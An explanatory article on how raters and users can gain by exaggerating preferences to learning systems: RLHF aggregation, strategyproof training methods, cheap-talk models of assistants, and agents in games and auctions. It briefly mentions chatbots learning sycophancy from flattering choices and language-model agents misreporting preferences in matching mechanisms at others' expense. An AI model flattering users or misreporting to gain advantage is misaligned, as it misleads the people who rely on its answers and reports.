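Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that a communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something as well as to perform the action. This understanding gives a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration its special meaning. People often already share it with each other, but a person may exaggerate to a machine in a way that another human would understand and the machine does not. Lee and colleagues give the example of speech recognition, where pronouncing words with extra care helps a human listener but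 can make the software less accurate.

The reassuring part of Milli and Dragan's proof does not cover this kind of exaggeration, because it counts behaviour as teaching only if it helps a robot that takes demonstrations literally. The 60 cm detour does not help if the robot copies distances, however helpful the person means to be. If the robot displayed "keep 60 cm from laptops" after the demonstration, the person could see the problem and correct the number directly.

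## Raters who exaggerate when a language model is trained

A thermostat, car charger or robot arm mostly learns from one person or household, but chatbot developers train a single assistant on the choices of many people. This gives people who disagree about how the assistant should answer a new reason to exaggerate, which is to outweigh each other.

### From choices to a trained assistant

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers usually assume that these choices follow the Bradley-Terry model:

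P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) ÷ (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Here r(a) is the score, or reward, of answer a, and P(a over b) is the probability that the rater prefers a to b. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. The rater picks a 73% of the time if a scores one point more than b, and 95% of the time if it scores three points more.

Training then works as follows:

1. The developers collect many choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. If raters picked a over b 73% of the time, a should score about one point more.
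2. They train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a number, to produce these scores. It can also score answers that no rater has seen.
3. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the original model.

If raters choose answer a over answer b 73% of the time, every rater could slightly prefer a, or 73% of raters could strongly prefer a and the rest strongly prefer b. The pooled data usually don't show who made each choice or how much it mattered to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps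 low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need the money, even though everyone answered honestly.

### How a false choice can pay

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry model trained on raters' pooled judgments ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the others. Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences under this rule, so raters can too.

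Suppose five raters compare every pair of three answers, A, B and C. Three of them prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to A and A to C. The two who want B exaggerate their dislike of A by claiming that C is better than A.

| | Comparisons won if all are honest | Comparisons won if two misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

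The false choices make B the highest-scoring answer. But the two raters have to guess correctly what the others want. If two of the others had ranked the answers A, C, B and the third had ranked them C, A, B, the same false choices would have made C win, the result the two raters like least.

In the first case, the Kemeny rule would have prevented the lie from working. It picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons, and it would have kept A on top because three of the five raters still preferred A to each alternative. According to *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026), this rule is strategyproof for up to three options if voters judge a ranking by how many pairs it orders differently from their own, but the paper's main result is negative.

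### Averages and medians

Exaggeration is easiest to see when raters report a number. Suppose three raters prefer answer lengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 (very brief) to 1 (exhaustive), and the developer trains the assistant to match the average of their reports. If all three report their true preferences, the average is 0.43. If the third rater reports 1.0 instead of 0.6, the average rises to 0.57, much closer to what that rater wants. To get exactly 0.6, the rater would have to report 1.1, which is off the scale.

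With the median, the middle of the three reports, the result is 0.5 whether the third rater reports 0.6 or 1.0. No rater gains by lying. The third rater could change the result only by reporting less than 0.5, which would make the answers even shorter, and the first only by reporting more than 0.5, which would make them longer. The second rater already has the preferred length.

Under averaging, the first rater can respond to the third by reporting 0, bringing the result back to 0.5. None of the three can then do better by changing their report. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) proves that averaging always has a stable outcome of this kind, and that all but at most one participant exaggerate as far as the scale allows. The paper also notes that averaging is still the most common rule in practice when people submit numbers.

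In this example, the exaggerations cancel out and the assistant ends up at the median anyway, but the developer has recorded preferences of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the developer later used these records to give each rater a personal version of the assistant, the third would get exhaustive answers despite wanting only fairly long ones.

The exaggerations do not always cancel out. If the raters wanted 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, honest reports would average 0.8. In the stable outcome, the first rater, who wanted fairly long answers, asks for very short ones by reporting 0.1. The other two report 1, and the average is 0.7.

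### What one rater can do to the others

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what happens when raters care how the finished assistant behaves. Each rater compares fixed pairs of answers and can judge them as if they had different preferences. The developer wants the assistant that gives raters the highest average satisfaction. A rater's satisfaction with an answer depends on features such as detail or warmth, each multiplied by the weight the rater gives it.

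In one of their examples, two answers are scored on two features, here called detail and warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the detail rater | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to the warmth rater | 0.50 | 0 |
| True total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
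| Value the detail rater claims | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false claim | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If the raters choose honestly, the developer trains the assistant to give answer A. But if the detail rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the developer trains it to give B instead. The detail rater's satisfaction then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the warmth rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie defeats MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to protect whichever rater is least satisfied.

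One rater can do far more damage by claiming to care about something that matters to nobody. Suppose nine raters each value answer A at 1. Answer B is worth 0.1 to a tenth rater and nothing to the others, but it ends with a rhyme. The tenth rater claims to value rhymes at 10 by choosing the rhyming answer almost every time, even over much better ones. A method that adds up everyone's apparent preferences will choose B, and the raters' true total satisfaction falls from 9 to 0.1. Using a similar example, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad.

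This worst case requires a method that estimates each rater's preferences separately and lets one rater express a preference strong enough to outweigh everybody else's. The proof also assumes the developer has unlimited comparisons from each rater, so collecting more data would not help.

### What strategyproof training costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that preventing such lies can make the assistant worse. In the worst case, an assistant trained on k raters with any strategyproof method provides only 1/k of the satisfaction that the best possible assistant would.

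Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The best assistant gives the second choice, for a total value of 9.9. A method that follows one fixed rater, or picks a rater at random, gives that rater's favourite, for a total of about 1.

The proof treats training as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that if an election has at least three possible winners and nobody can ever gain by lying, one fixed voter always decides the result. If the election can use chance, it can also choose at random among deciding voters and rules that only pick between two options fixed in advance. A two-option rule would do well in the example if the shared second choice were one of its options. But with many possible answers, any of which could be the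 shared second choice, such rules will usually miss it. Under a method that found the shared second choice in every such case, raters could sometimes gain by lying.

To escape this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption. The developer must be able to adjust each feature of the assistant's answers independently, for example by adding detail without losing warmth. The ten raters' case breaks this assumption, because giving one person's favourite answer means not giving anybody else's. Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

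1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each rater's choices, to estimate the weight that the rater puts on each feature. These are the maximum likelihood estimates, or MLEs.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate, because each rater makes a limited number of comparisons.
3. Take the median across raters for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the assistant that does best under whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.

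Suppose three raters put weights of −1, 2 and 3 on detail. The median is 2, so the developer makes the answers more detailed. The rater who dislikes detail could claim a weight of −100 and the median would still be 2.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in its estimates can let a rater gain by lying. The maximum gain is roughly proportional to √(d ÷ n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore roughly halves the maximum gain, provided the comparisons cover the whole range of ways the assistant might behave.

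The assistant's shortfall from the best possible one is at most roughly

√(d ÷ k) + k × √(d ÷ n)

leaving out constants and some smaller factors. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. The method also requires a record of who made each choice, which ordinary pooling does not.

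The first term also relies on the median of many raters' weights being close to their average, which fails when preferences are lopsided. If eight in ten raters put a weight of −1 on some feature and the other two put a weight of 6 on it, the average is 0.4 but the median is −1, and adding more raters in the same proportions changes neither. Students who need the Pell Grant could lose out this way even if nobody lied. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not test their method on people or on a language model.

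Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more encouraging result about ordinary pooled training. Nobody gains by lying if raters always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, and the assistant gets the same mix of questions in use as in training.

Lying helped the two raters who pushed B ahead of A in the earlier example because the developer used only the top-scoring answer. In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, the assistant instead repeatedly chooses between two answers, and on average its choices benefit or harm people as much as following a randomly chosen rater each time would. Falsely picking C over A makes the assistant more likely to give C when the alternative is A, which is worse for the raters who lied.

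In this model, raters can still exaggerate by being too consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who prefers one answer by 0.4 points picks it only 60% of the time. By picking it every time, the rater gives a mild preference the influence of a strong one. Once everyone does this, nobody can exaggerate further, but the choices no longer show who cares most.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no upper limit when a few people care strongly about something and most people mildly want the opposite. They found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 people. They estimated what those people wanted by assuming that they chose honestly.

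*The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who repeatedly select which outputs the next version of an assistant will learn from, and also finds that neither can gain in the long run by misreporting its preferences. Whether exaggeration helps a rater therefore depends heavily on how the developer uses raters' choices to train the assistant, and raters seldom know those details.

### Charging or paying for honest reports

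Another approach is to make people pay for their influence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine several hospitals, or departments of one company, that share the cost of a custom model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting, for example by scoring its least favourite answers even lower than it thinks they deserve.

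Their solution extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a standard tool from economics. Each group pays for the loss its participation causes the others. In the example with detail and warmth, the warmth rater would get 0.5 if the detail rater were absent. If the detail rater is honest, the warmth rater still gets 0.5, so the detail rater pays nothing and keeps a satisfaction of 0.5. If the detail rater lies, the warmth rater gets nothing, so the detail rater pays 0.5 and is left with 0.25, less than the 0.5 from being honest.

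Sun and colleagues tested this with Llama-2 7B, an early language model from Meta. In one test, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. A group got a model it liked better when it overstated its size or exaggerated how much its preferences conflicted with the other group's. With the payments, honesty gave the best result in every case they tested. The groups were reward models that the researchers programmed to misreport, so the experiment shows that misreporting works but doesn't test whether people would do it.

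Calculating the exact payments requires retraining the model once without each group, so ten hospitals would require ten extra runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using versions saved during the main run, or stopping the extra runs early. The first shortcut weakens the guarantee of honesty, and the second can produce negative payments, meaning the developer would have to pay the group.

Charging for influence makes little sense for raters hired by a developer, though it may suit hospitals that are buying a model. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose paying raters for agreeing with each other. A rater who ranks four answers in effect makes six comparisons, and earns more for each one that matches the ranking of a randomly chosen colleague. Chen and colleagues prove that raters do best by reporting honestly if they all have a noisy view of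 the same underlying order of quality. In tests on simulated rankings and on real data about people's favourite sushi, the payments also tracked the quality of a rater's report well.

The assumption of a shared order matters because paying raters for agreement gives someone who prefers blunt answers a reason to choose friendly ones if they know that most colleagues prefer those. Paying for agreement would suit questions such as which summary contains fewer errors, but on questions of taste it could hide disagreement that a developer needs to know about. The proof also assumes that raters want to maximise their pay, but someone who cares more about the finished assistant might accept less money to influence it.

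*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) rewards raters with future influence instead of money. In its main example, drivers judge which of two AI-written traffic reports is right, and road sensors later reveal the answer. Accurate drivers' judgments then count for more in the next round. Hao and Duan prove that this makes honesty worthwhile, and that the system's average shortfall relative to the most accurate driver shrinks towards zero. If the system takes the median judgment instead, the shortfall never disappears, because the most accurate driver never gets full control. This method also needs questions with a right answer, so it doesn't suit questions of preference, such as how warm a chatbot should be.

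Paying raters for accuracy is also harder when an AI system suggests the answers. A rater who approves every suggestion without reading it will usually be right, so only a large bonus makes checking worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes mixing in items that the developer audits. This addresses laziness, which is probably more common among paid raters than exaggeration.

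### Do raters really exaggerate?

No known field study shows paid raters or chatbot users exaggerating their choices to influence a model's training. The evidence that they might comes from proofs and simulations. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers, but it supports this with the theoretical argument about Borda counts. Exaggeration would also be hard to detect, because a rater who always picks the shorter answer may strongly prefer short answers.

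The closest real examples come from other kinds of work. Hao and Duan cite studies in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk lied about having the experience, background or devices that a better-paid task required. Those workers lied about themselves to get paid, which is different from misstating their preferences to influence a result. Hao and Duan also mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, which they say is because the forecasters want more influence. The forecasters may instead want to avoid complaints from people caught in unexpected rain.

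Paid raters have reasons not to exaggerate. They usually follow written guidelines, may never use the finished assistant and could lose work if their choices look odd. Each also has very little influence. If 1,000 raters report a preferred answer length and the developer takes the average, someone who reports 1.0 instead of 0.6 changes the result by 0.0004. A hundred raters doing the same would change it by 0.04, so coordination is a greater concern. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that raters may have ideological motives. A politically divisive topic could give many of them the same reason to exaggerate, even if they don't coordinate.

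Even when raters don't exaggerate, their disagreements can measurably affect a reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues used data in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful and honest answer, and others the less harmful one. The raters followed their instructions, but the pooled data did not show which instructions each had received. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, compared with 25% for a model trained on both sets. The figure fell to 13% when the researchers instead estimated a range of scores for each answer and used the low end. Honest raters can also teach a chatbot sycophancy by choosing answers that flatter them.

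Chatbot users who click thumbs up or thumbs down have more reason than contracted raters to care about the outcome, because they will go on using the chatbot. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that research on incentives has typically assumed contracted professionals, who probably have the least at stake. Users do change their feedback when they think it matters. In the music-player experiment, people rated more songs after hearing that ratings would count for more, and some TikTok users press "like" on videos they do not enjoy. But a music or video app can respond to one person within minutes, while a thumbs down in a chatbot may affect a model released months later, and only as one click among millions.

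Many users may not expect to benefit from giving feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study of feedback tools at eBay, found that requests for feedback often left out how it would help the user. Someone who sees no benefit in giving feedback has little reason to give it strategically. If companies start to promise that feedback will improve a user's own assistant, they may get more of it, but they will also give people a reason to exaggerate.

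Leaving aside outsiders who poison training data, the threat seems most realistic when a few organisations share a model, as in the hospital example. Each organisation has a large influence on the model, knows how the developer will combine the reports, and will use the result for years. If a hospital also trains a smaller model just for itself, the developer could compare the preferences it reports for the two models. A hospital that wants moderately cautious answers from its own model but demands extreme caution from the shared one may be exaggerating, though it may also plan to use the two models differently.

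## Why it can pay to mislead a learner

Raters who share a chatbot may exaggerate to outweigh each other, but someone with their own assistant can also gain by misleading it. Economists have modelled two reasons. The assistant may pursue an aim its user only partly shares, such as saving energy. Or it may pursue only its user's aims but interact with other people's agents, which adapt to what it does.

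### What a small disagreement costs

In a simple example, a heating assistant controls a dial that runs from 15 to 25°C, written here as a scale from 0 to 1. Each evening, one setting, x, best balances comfort and energy use. It depends on how cold the user feels, which only the user knows. The assistant would choose x if it knew it. The user cares slightly less about saving energy and wants x + 0.05, or half a degree warmer. All values of x are equally likely, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual setting and the one it prefers.

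Crawford and Sobel analysed situations like this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Economists call them cheap talk because messages are free to send and nobody can check them.

If the assistant took reports at face value, the user would report x + 0.05 and get exactly the setting they wanted. If the assistant expected this and subtracted 0.05, the user would add 0.10 instead. Whatever amount the assistant subtracts, the user gains by adding 0.05 more than that, so the assistant cannot trust exact reports.

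Vaguer messages can be trusted if moving up to the next one would overshoot what the user wants. Suppose each message covers a range of balanced settings, and the assistant responds with the middle of that range. A user on the boundary between two ranges must like both responses equally, or people near the boundary would switch messages. If the boundary is at t, the range below it has length ℓ and the range above it has length ℓ′, the two responses are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. The user at the boundary wants t + 0.05, which must be halfway between them:

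t + (ℓ′ − ℓ) ÷ 4 = t + 0.05

So ℓ′ = ℓ + 0.2, and each range must be 0.2 longer than the one below it. Four ranges would take up more than 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. Three ranges fit if 3ℓ + 0.6 = 1, where ℓ is the length of the first range. That length is about 0.13, so the cut-offs are at about 0.13 and 0.47.

| Message | Balanced settings it covers | Assistant's response | On the dial |
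|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly cold" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 | 15.7°C |
| "Cold" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 | 18.0°C |
| "Very cold" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | 22.3°C |

A slider with a hundred positions could give the assistant no more information than these three messages. The top range is the widest because users are tempted to overstate how cold they are, so the assistant learns the least from a claim to be very cold.

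As the disagreement grows, fewer messages are possible. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, calculate a maximum of seven when the user wants 0.01 more than the assistant, four at 0.04 and two at 0.12. At 0.25 or more, the user's messages convey nothing. In each case there can also be fewer messages than the maximum, or none, but Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do best with the most messages. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

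With three messages, the room is typically about 1.4°C away from the temperature the user wants (the square root of the average squared distance). If the user reported honestly and the assistant believed them, the gap would be half a degree. The user would therefore benefit from being able to promise honesty, but on any given evening they could get the room closer to the temperature they want by breaking that promise.

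In this example, the assistant would also meet its own aim better by carrying out whatever the user entered than by trying to interpret a request it treats as unreliable. Its interpretation typically leads to a setting 1.3°C away from the balanced one, whereas following the user's entry would make the room at most half a degree too warm.

The model assumes that both sides know the size of the disagreement, how likely each balanced setting is and how the other side uses the messages. A user who misjudges the assistant can end up with a worse result. If the balanced setting is 16°C, a user who believes the assistant is naive will enter 16.5°C. An assistant that distinguishes only the three ranges will read this as "cold" and heat to 18°C. Entering 16°C would have produced 15.7°C, which is closer to the 16.5°C the user wants. An assistant that wrongly suspects a disagreement throws away detail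 that an honest user has given it.

People also seem to be more honest than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people revealed less when their interests differed more from the other party's, but still often revealed more than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

### The record a naive assistant keeps

A naive assistant avoids most of these losses in the short run. The user adds half a degree and gets the temperature they want, which is only half a degree warmer than the assistant would have chosen.

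The record overstates the temperature people need by about half a degree. If the manufacturer used it to choose a default that balances comfort and energy, the default would be too warm.

### How discounting hurts honest users

Many users do not know whether an assistant takes them at their word. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, modelled this uncertainty with financial analysts and writers of recommendation letters in mind. In one version, the receiver is naive with probability α and otherwise knows that the sender inflates and corrects for it. If the sender wants b more than the receiver would choose, there is a stable outcome in which the sender reports

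x + b ÷ α

A receiver that knows this subtracts b ÷ α and learns x exactly.

In the heating example, b is half a degree. If the user thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant is naive, they add 2°C. An assistant that discounts the exaggeration will subtract the 2°C and leave the room half a degree cooler than the user wants. A naive one will make it 1.5°C too warm. Adding slightly more would help in the first case and hurt in the second, and the two effects balance because 0.75 × 0.5 equals 0.25 × 1.5. The risk of being taken literally limits how much the user exaggerates, which is why the user can convey exact information here but not in Crawford and Sobel's model.

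In this version, everyone who sends a report inflates it. The table also shows what would happen to an honest user who wanted the same extra half degree but entered only the balanced setting.

| Chance the user gives to a naive assistant | Amount the user adds | Room if the assistant is naive | Room if it discounts | Honest user's room if it discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1°C | 0.5°C too warm | 0.5°C too cool | 1.5°C too cool |
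| 25% | 2°C | 1.5°C too warm | 0.5°C too cool | 2.5°C too cool |
| 10% | 5°C | 4.5°C too warm | 0.5°C too cool | 5.5°C too cool |

The more users expect the assistant to discount their reports, the more they inflate them, and the worse the results for honest users. Honest users are worse off with a discounting assistant than with a naive one, which would leave them only half a degree too cool. Honest drivers face the same problem if a car charger scales down everyone's request. Kartik and colleagues also describe a model by Blanes in which some senders may be truthful and a higher report makes the receiver more suspicious. There, honest people with unusually great needs would have the most trouble being believed.

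A user may exaggerate even if their estimate of α is wrong. Kartik and colleagues point out that a sender will inflate their message as long as they believe the receiver might be naive, even if it never is. But the assistant can correct for this properly only if it knows what the user believes. If a user adds 1°C to their request and the assistant expects them to add 2°C, the room ends up 1.5°C cooler than the user wants, even though the user exaggerated.

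The exact result also needs a scale with no upper limit. On a dial that stops at 25°C, the people who feel coldest all have to give the same answer, so the assistant cannot tell them apart. A car charger has a similar limit, because nobody can ask for more than a full battery.

In another version, the receiver always discounts, but lying has a drawback for the sender, such as effort, a penalty or a bad conscience. The sender again inflates, by an amount that approaches b ÷ k, where k measures how quickly the drawback grows with the size of the lie. Halving k doubles this limit. That may be one reason false requests seem more common in car-charging apps than on thermostats.

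### Language models in the user's role

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model took the user's role in the heating example. It saw a number between 0 and 1 and wrote a message to a receiver, with the goal of pushing the receiver's choice up by a stated amount.

The models were rarely vague. They usually reported the true number plus their target increase. When the target was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. This would work perfectly on a receiver that took the reports at face value. But the receiver in the experiment was a statistical program that had learned how messages related to the true numbers, so it subtracted the extra and the models gained nothing. It made little difference whether the instructions emphasised honesty or the model's own payoff.

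The researchers then told the models how many ranges the theory allows. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four models without built-in reasoning almost never did. The hint usually made the models' results worse, because a sender gains nothing by being vague when the receiver has already worked out the exaggeration.

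The receiver could learn to correct the messages only because the researchers gave it the true numbers, whereas a thermostat has no record of how cold people really feel.

A model that misjudges its audience may also exaggerate less than it profitably could. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language model reported its confidence to a user, who then decided whether to delegate a task to it for a fee. The model manipulated its reports less than the theory predicted. One reason was that it put the chance of delegation at only 68% on average in cases where the user was certain to delegate after a confident report.

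### Misleading an agent that is on your side

Users still have an incentive to lie when the agent has no aim of its own. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied users who each report their preferences to a learning agent. The agents then play the same game against each other repeatedly, and each user's result is their average payoff over all the rounds, measured by their true preferences.

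The agents minimise regret. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight. Over many rounds, the average regret shrinks towards zero. Such an agent responds well to how the others have behaved, but it does not account for how its own behaviour will change theirs. A user who anticipates that change can enter false preferences so that the agent acts in a way that draws a better response from the others.

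Kolumbus and Nisan analysed three classes of games. In the first, players can find the outcome by repeatedly ruling out actions that are always worse than some alternative. The payoffs below, from one of their examples, are for a user whose agent chooses between Top and Bottom.

| | Other agent plays Left | Other agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

The first user gets 1 more from Bottom than from Top, whichever action the other agent plays. The other user does best with Left if the first agent plays Bottom, and with Right if it plays Top. If both users are honest, the agents settle on Bottom and Left, and the first user gets 2.

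If the first user claims that Top and Left is worth 5, their agent no longer sees Bottom as always better. It plays Top half the time, and the other agent responds by playing Right three-quarters of the time. The first user's average payoff, measured by their true preferences, rises to 3. Overstating the value of the outcome they like least helps the user because it makes their agent willing to play Top, which draws the other agent towards Right.

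The second user can then gain by claiming that Left is almost as good as Right when the first agent plays Top. The agents end up playing Top and Right nearly all the time, which is better for both users than the result of honest reports. The proof that such lies can benefit the user who tells them covers any game in this class where a player would do better by committing to an action first and letting the other respond.

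In the second class, two firms decide how much to produce. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, put into pounds, the price starts at £1 and falls by 1p for every 10,000 items the firms make between them, and each item costs 50p to make. Each firm tells its agent its costs, and the agent chooses how much to produce.

| | Both honest | First firm enters 37.5p | Both enter 40p |
|---|---|---|---|
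| First firm's output | 167,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Second firm's output | 167,000 | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| Price | 67p | 62.5p | 60p |
| First firm's profit | £27,800 | £31,300 | £20,000 |
| Second firm's profit | £27,800 | £15,600 | £20,000 |

When the first firm understates its costs, its agent produces more and the other agent cuts back. When both firms do this, neither can gain by changing its entry, but both earn less than if they had been honest. Customers benefit from the lower price. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes understate them enough to drive the rival out of the market and earn more than if it had been honest.

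The lie raises the first firm's profit only if the other agent adapts. If the second firm's output stayed at 167,000 items and the first firm still entered 37.5p, the first firm's agent would make about 229,000 items and the firm's profit would fall to £23,900.

In the third class, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, as in matching pennies. Either user can gain by misreporting while the other is honest. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, a user who gets 2 when both agents play heads can claim to get only 1. The other agent then plays heads more often, and the first user's average payoff rises from 1/5 to 1/3. Once neither user can gain by changing their report, however, both get the same payoffs as if they had been honest. In the example, both reports still misstate what the users want, with the first user claiming 3 instead of 2 and the second claiming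 1/3 instead of 3.

To choose a beneficial lie, a user needs to know roughly what the other users want, what those users have told their agents, and how the agents learn. The theory also assumes that preferences stay fixed over a very long series of rounds. Few people will know this much about each other, although a large advertiser that places thousands of similar bids a day could experiment.

### Why the price rule matters

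Advertisers already use such agents to bid for space next to search results. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) compared two common auction rules in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*. The highest bidder wins under both rules, but pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. When people bid for themselves, the second-price auction is strategyproof, meaning they have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, they gain by bidding less than it is worth to them.

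This reverses when learning agents do the bidding. In one simulation, two agents with reported values of 1 and 0.5 competed in a long series of second-price auctions. Both used a common method called multiplicative weights, which starts by trying all bids equally and gradually favours those that earn more. The agent with the higher value soon learned to bid above 0.5 and won almost every time. The other agent then lost no matter what it bid, so it had no reason to prefer one bid to another and kept bidding anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Because the winner pays the losing bid, it paid about 0.27 on average, well below 0.5.

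Now suppose the first user's true value is 0.4. If they enter it honestly, their agent will nearly always lose to the one with 0.5. But if they enter 1, their agent will win and pay 0.27.

| | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from entering 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average price after entering 1 | 0.27 | about 0.50 |
| Average gain from entering 1 | 0.13 | −0.10 |

In the first-price auction, the winning agent pays its own bid, so it has a reason to try lower ones. Whenever it bids too far below 0.5, the other agent can win at a profit and learns to bid higher. The winner eventually pays about 0.5, and a user who exaggerates buys at a loss. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for a broad group of learning methods that rarely choose bids with a poor record, if the bidding pattern settles.

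Exaggerating can also backfire in a second-price auction if the user misjudges the competition. If the other user had entered 0.9, the average price would be at least 0.45, and the user who values the item at 0.4 would lose money if they won.

Designers can change the incentive without changing the price rule. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier work in which all the agents first bid at random for a long time. This gave them enough experience to learn to bid their reported values, so the winner paid the full second price.

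Users can sometimes gain by being dishonest even under a first-price rule. When Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots at once, one user did best by exaggerating as much as possible and the other by understating somewhat. The auctioneer then received only 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both users were honest. Kolumbus and Nisan expect smaller losses in real auctions with many advertisers.

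The agents in these auctions only adjust their bids. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) also allows side payments, and shows that a bidder in a second-price auction can offer the others tiny sums that lead their agents to bid zero. The auctioneer may then earn nothing.

### Reporting a target instead of a value

Many advertisers give their bidding agent a target, such as an average cost of at most £10 per sale, and the agent tries to get as many sales as possible within it. Liaw and Zhu (2025) ask in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* whether advertisers should report this target honestly. This is complicated because the same reports can lead to different outcomes, depending on which bids the agents settle on.

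Suppose honesty could bring an advertiser between 40 and 60 sales, while claiming a false target of £8 could bring between 35 and 55. A strict test, from earlier work by Alimohammadi and colleagues, requires the worst result of honesty to be at least as good as the best result of any lie. Honesty fails this test because 40 is less than 55. Both first-price and second-price auctions can fail it. Liaw and Zhu propose comparing the worst results with each other and the best results with each other. Honesty then passes, because 40 is more than 35 and 60 is more than 55. They prove that second-price auctions always pass both comparisons, although the proof covers only two advertisers when each agent must bid the same multiple of its value in every auction.

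This is consistent with Kolumbus and Nisan. The profitable lie in the second-price example was an exaggeration, whereas Liaw and Zhu consider only reports below the true target, because a higher one could make the advertiser pay more than they can accept.

### Agents that take instructions in words

The bidding agents in these models accept a value for an item and decide how to bid, so a user who wants a different strategy has to enter a false value. An agent built on a language model could accept the value and the strategy separately. The user might write that an item is worth 0.4 to them but that the agent should bid as if it were worth 1, which would keep the record of what the user wants accurate.

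Users could also leave the strategy to the agent, but recent tests suggest agents do not always choose well. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had language models submit ranked preferences under several rules for pairing people with places. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills places from people's first choices before considering their second, agents that misreported got better matches at others' expense. Under EADA, a more complicated rule, misreporting often hurt the agent that did it. These agents misled the matching system, and the study did not test whether people would mislead their agents.

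In negotiations, a user might even gain by keeping information from their agent. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had language models bargain over a price by text, sometimes with one side knowing the other's limit. The side without this knowledge did better, because informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more, although game theory predicts that the knowledge should help. A buyer who knows the lowest price a seller would accept might therefore get a better deal by not telling the agent.
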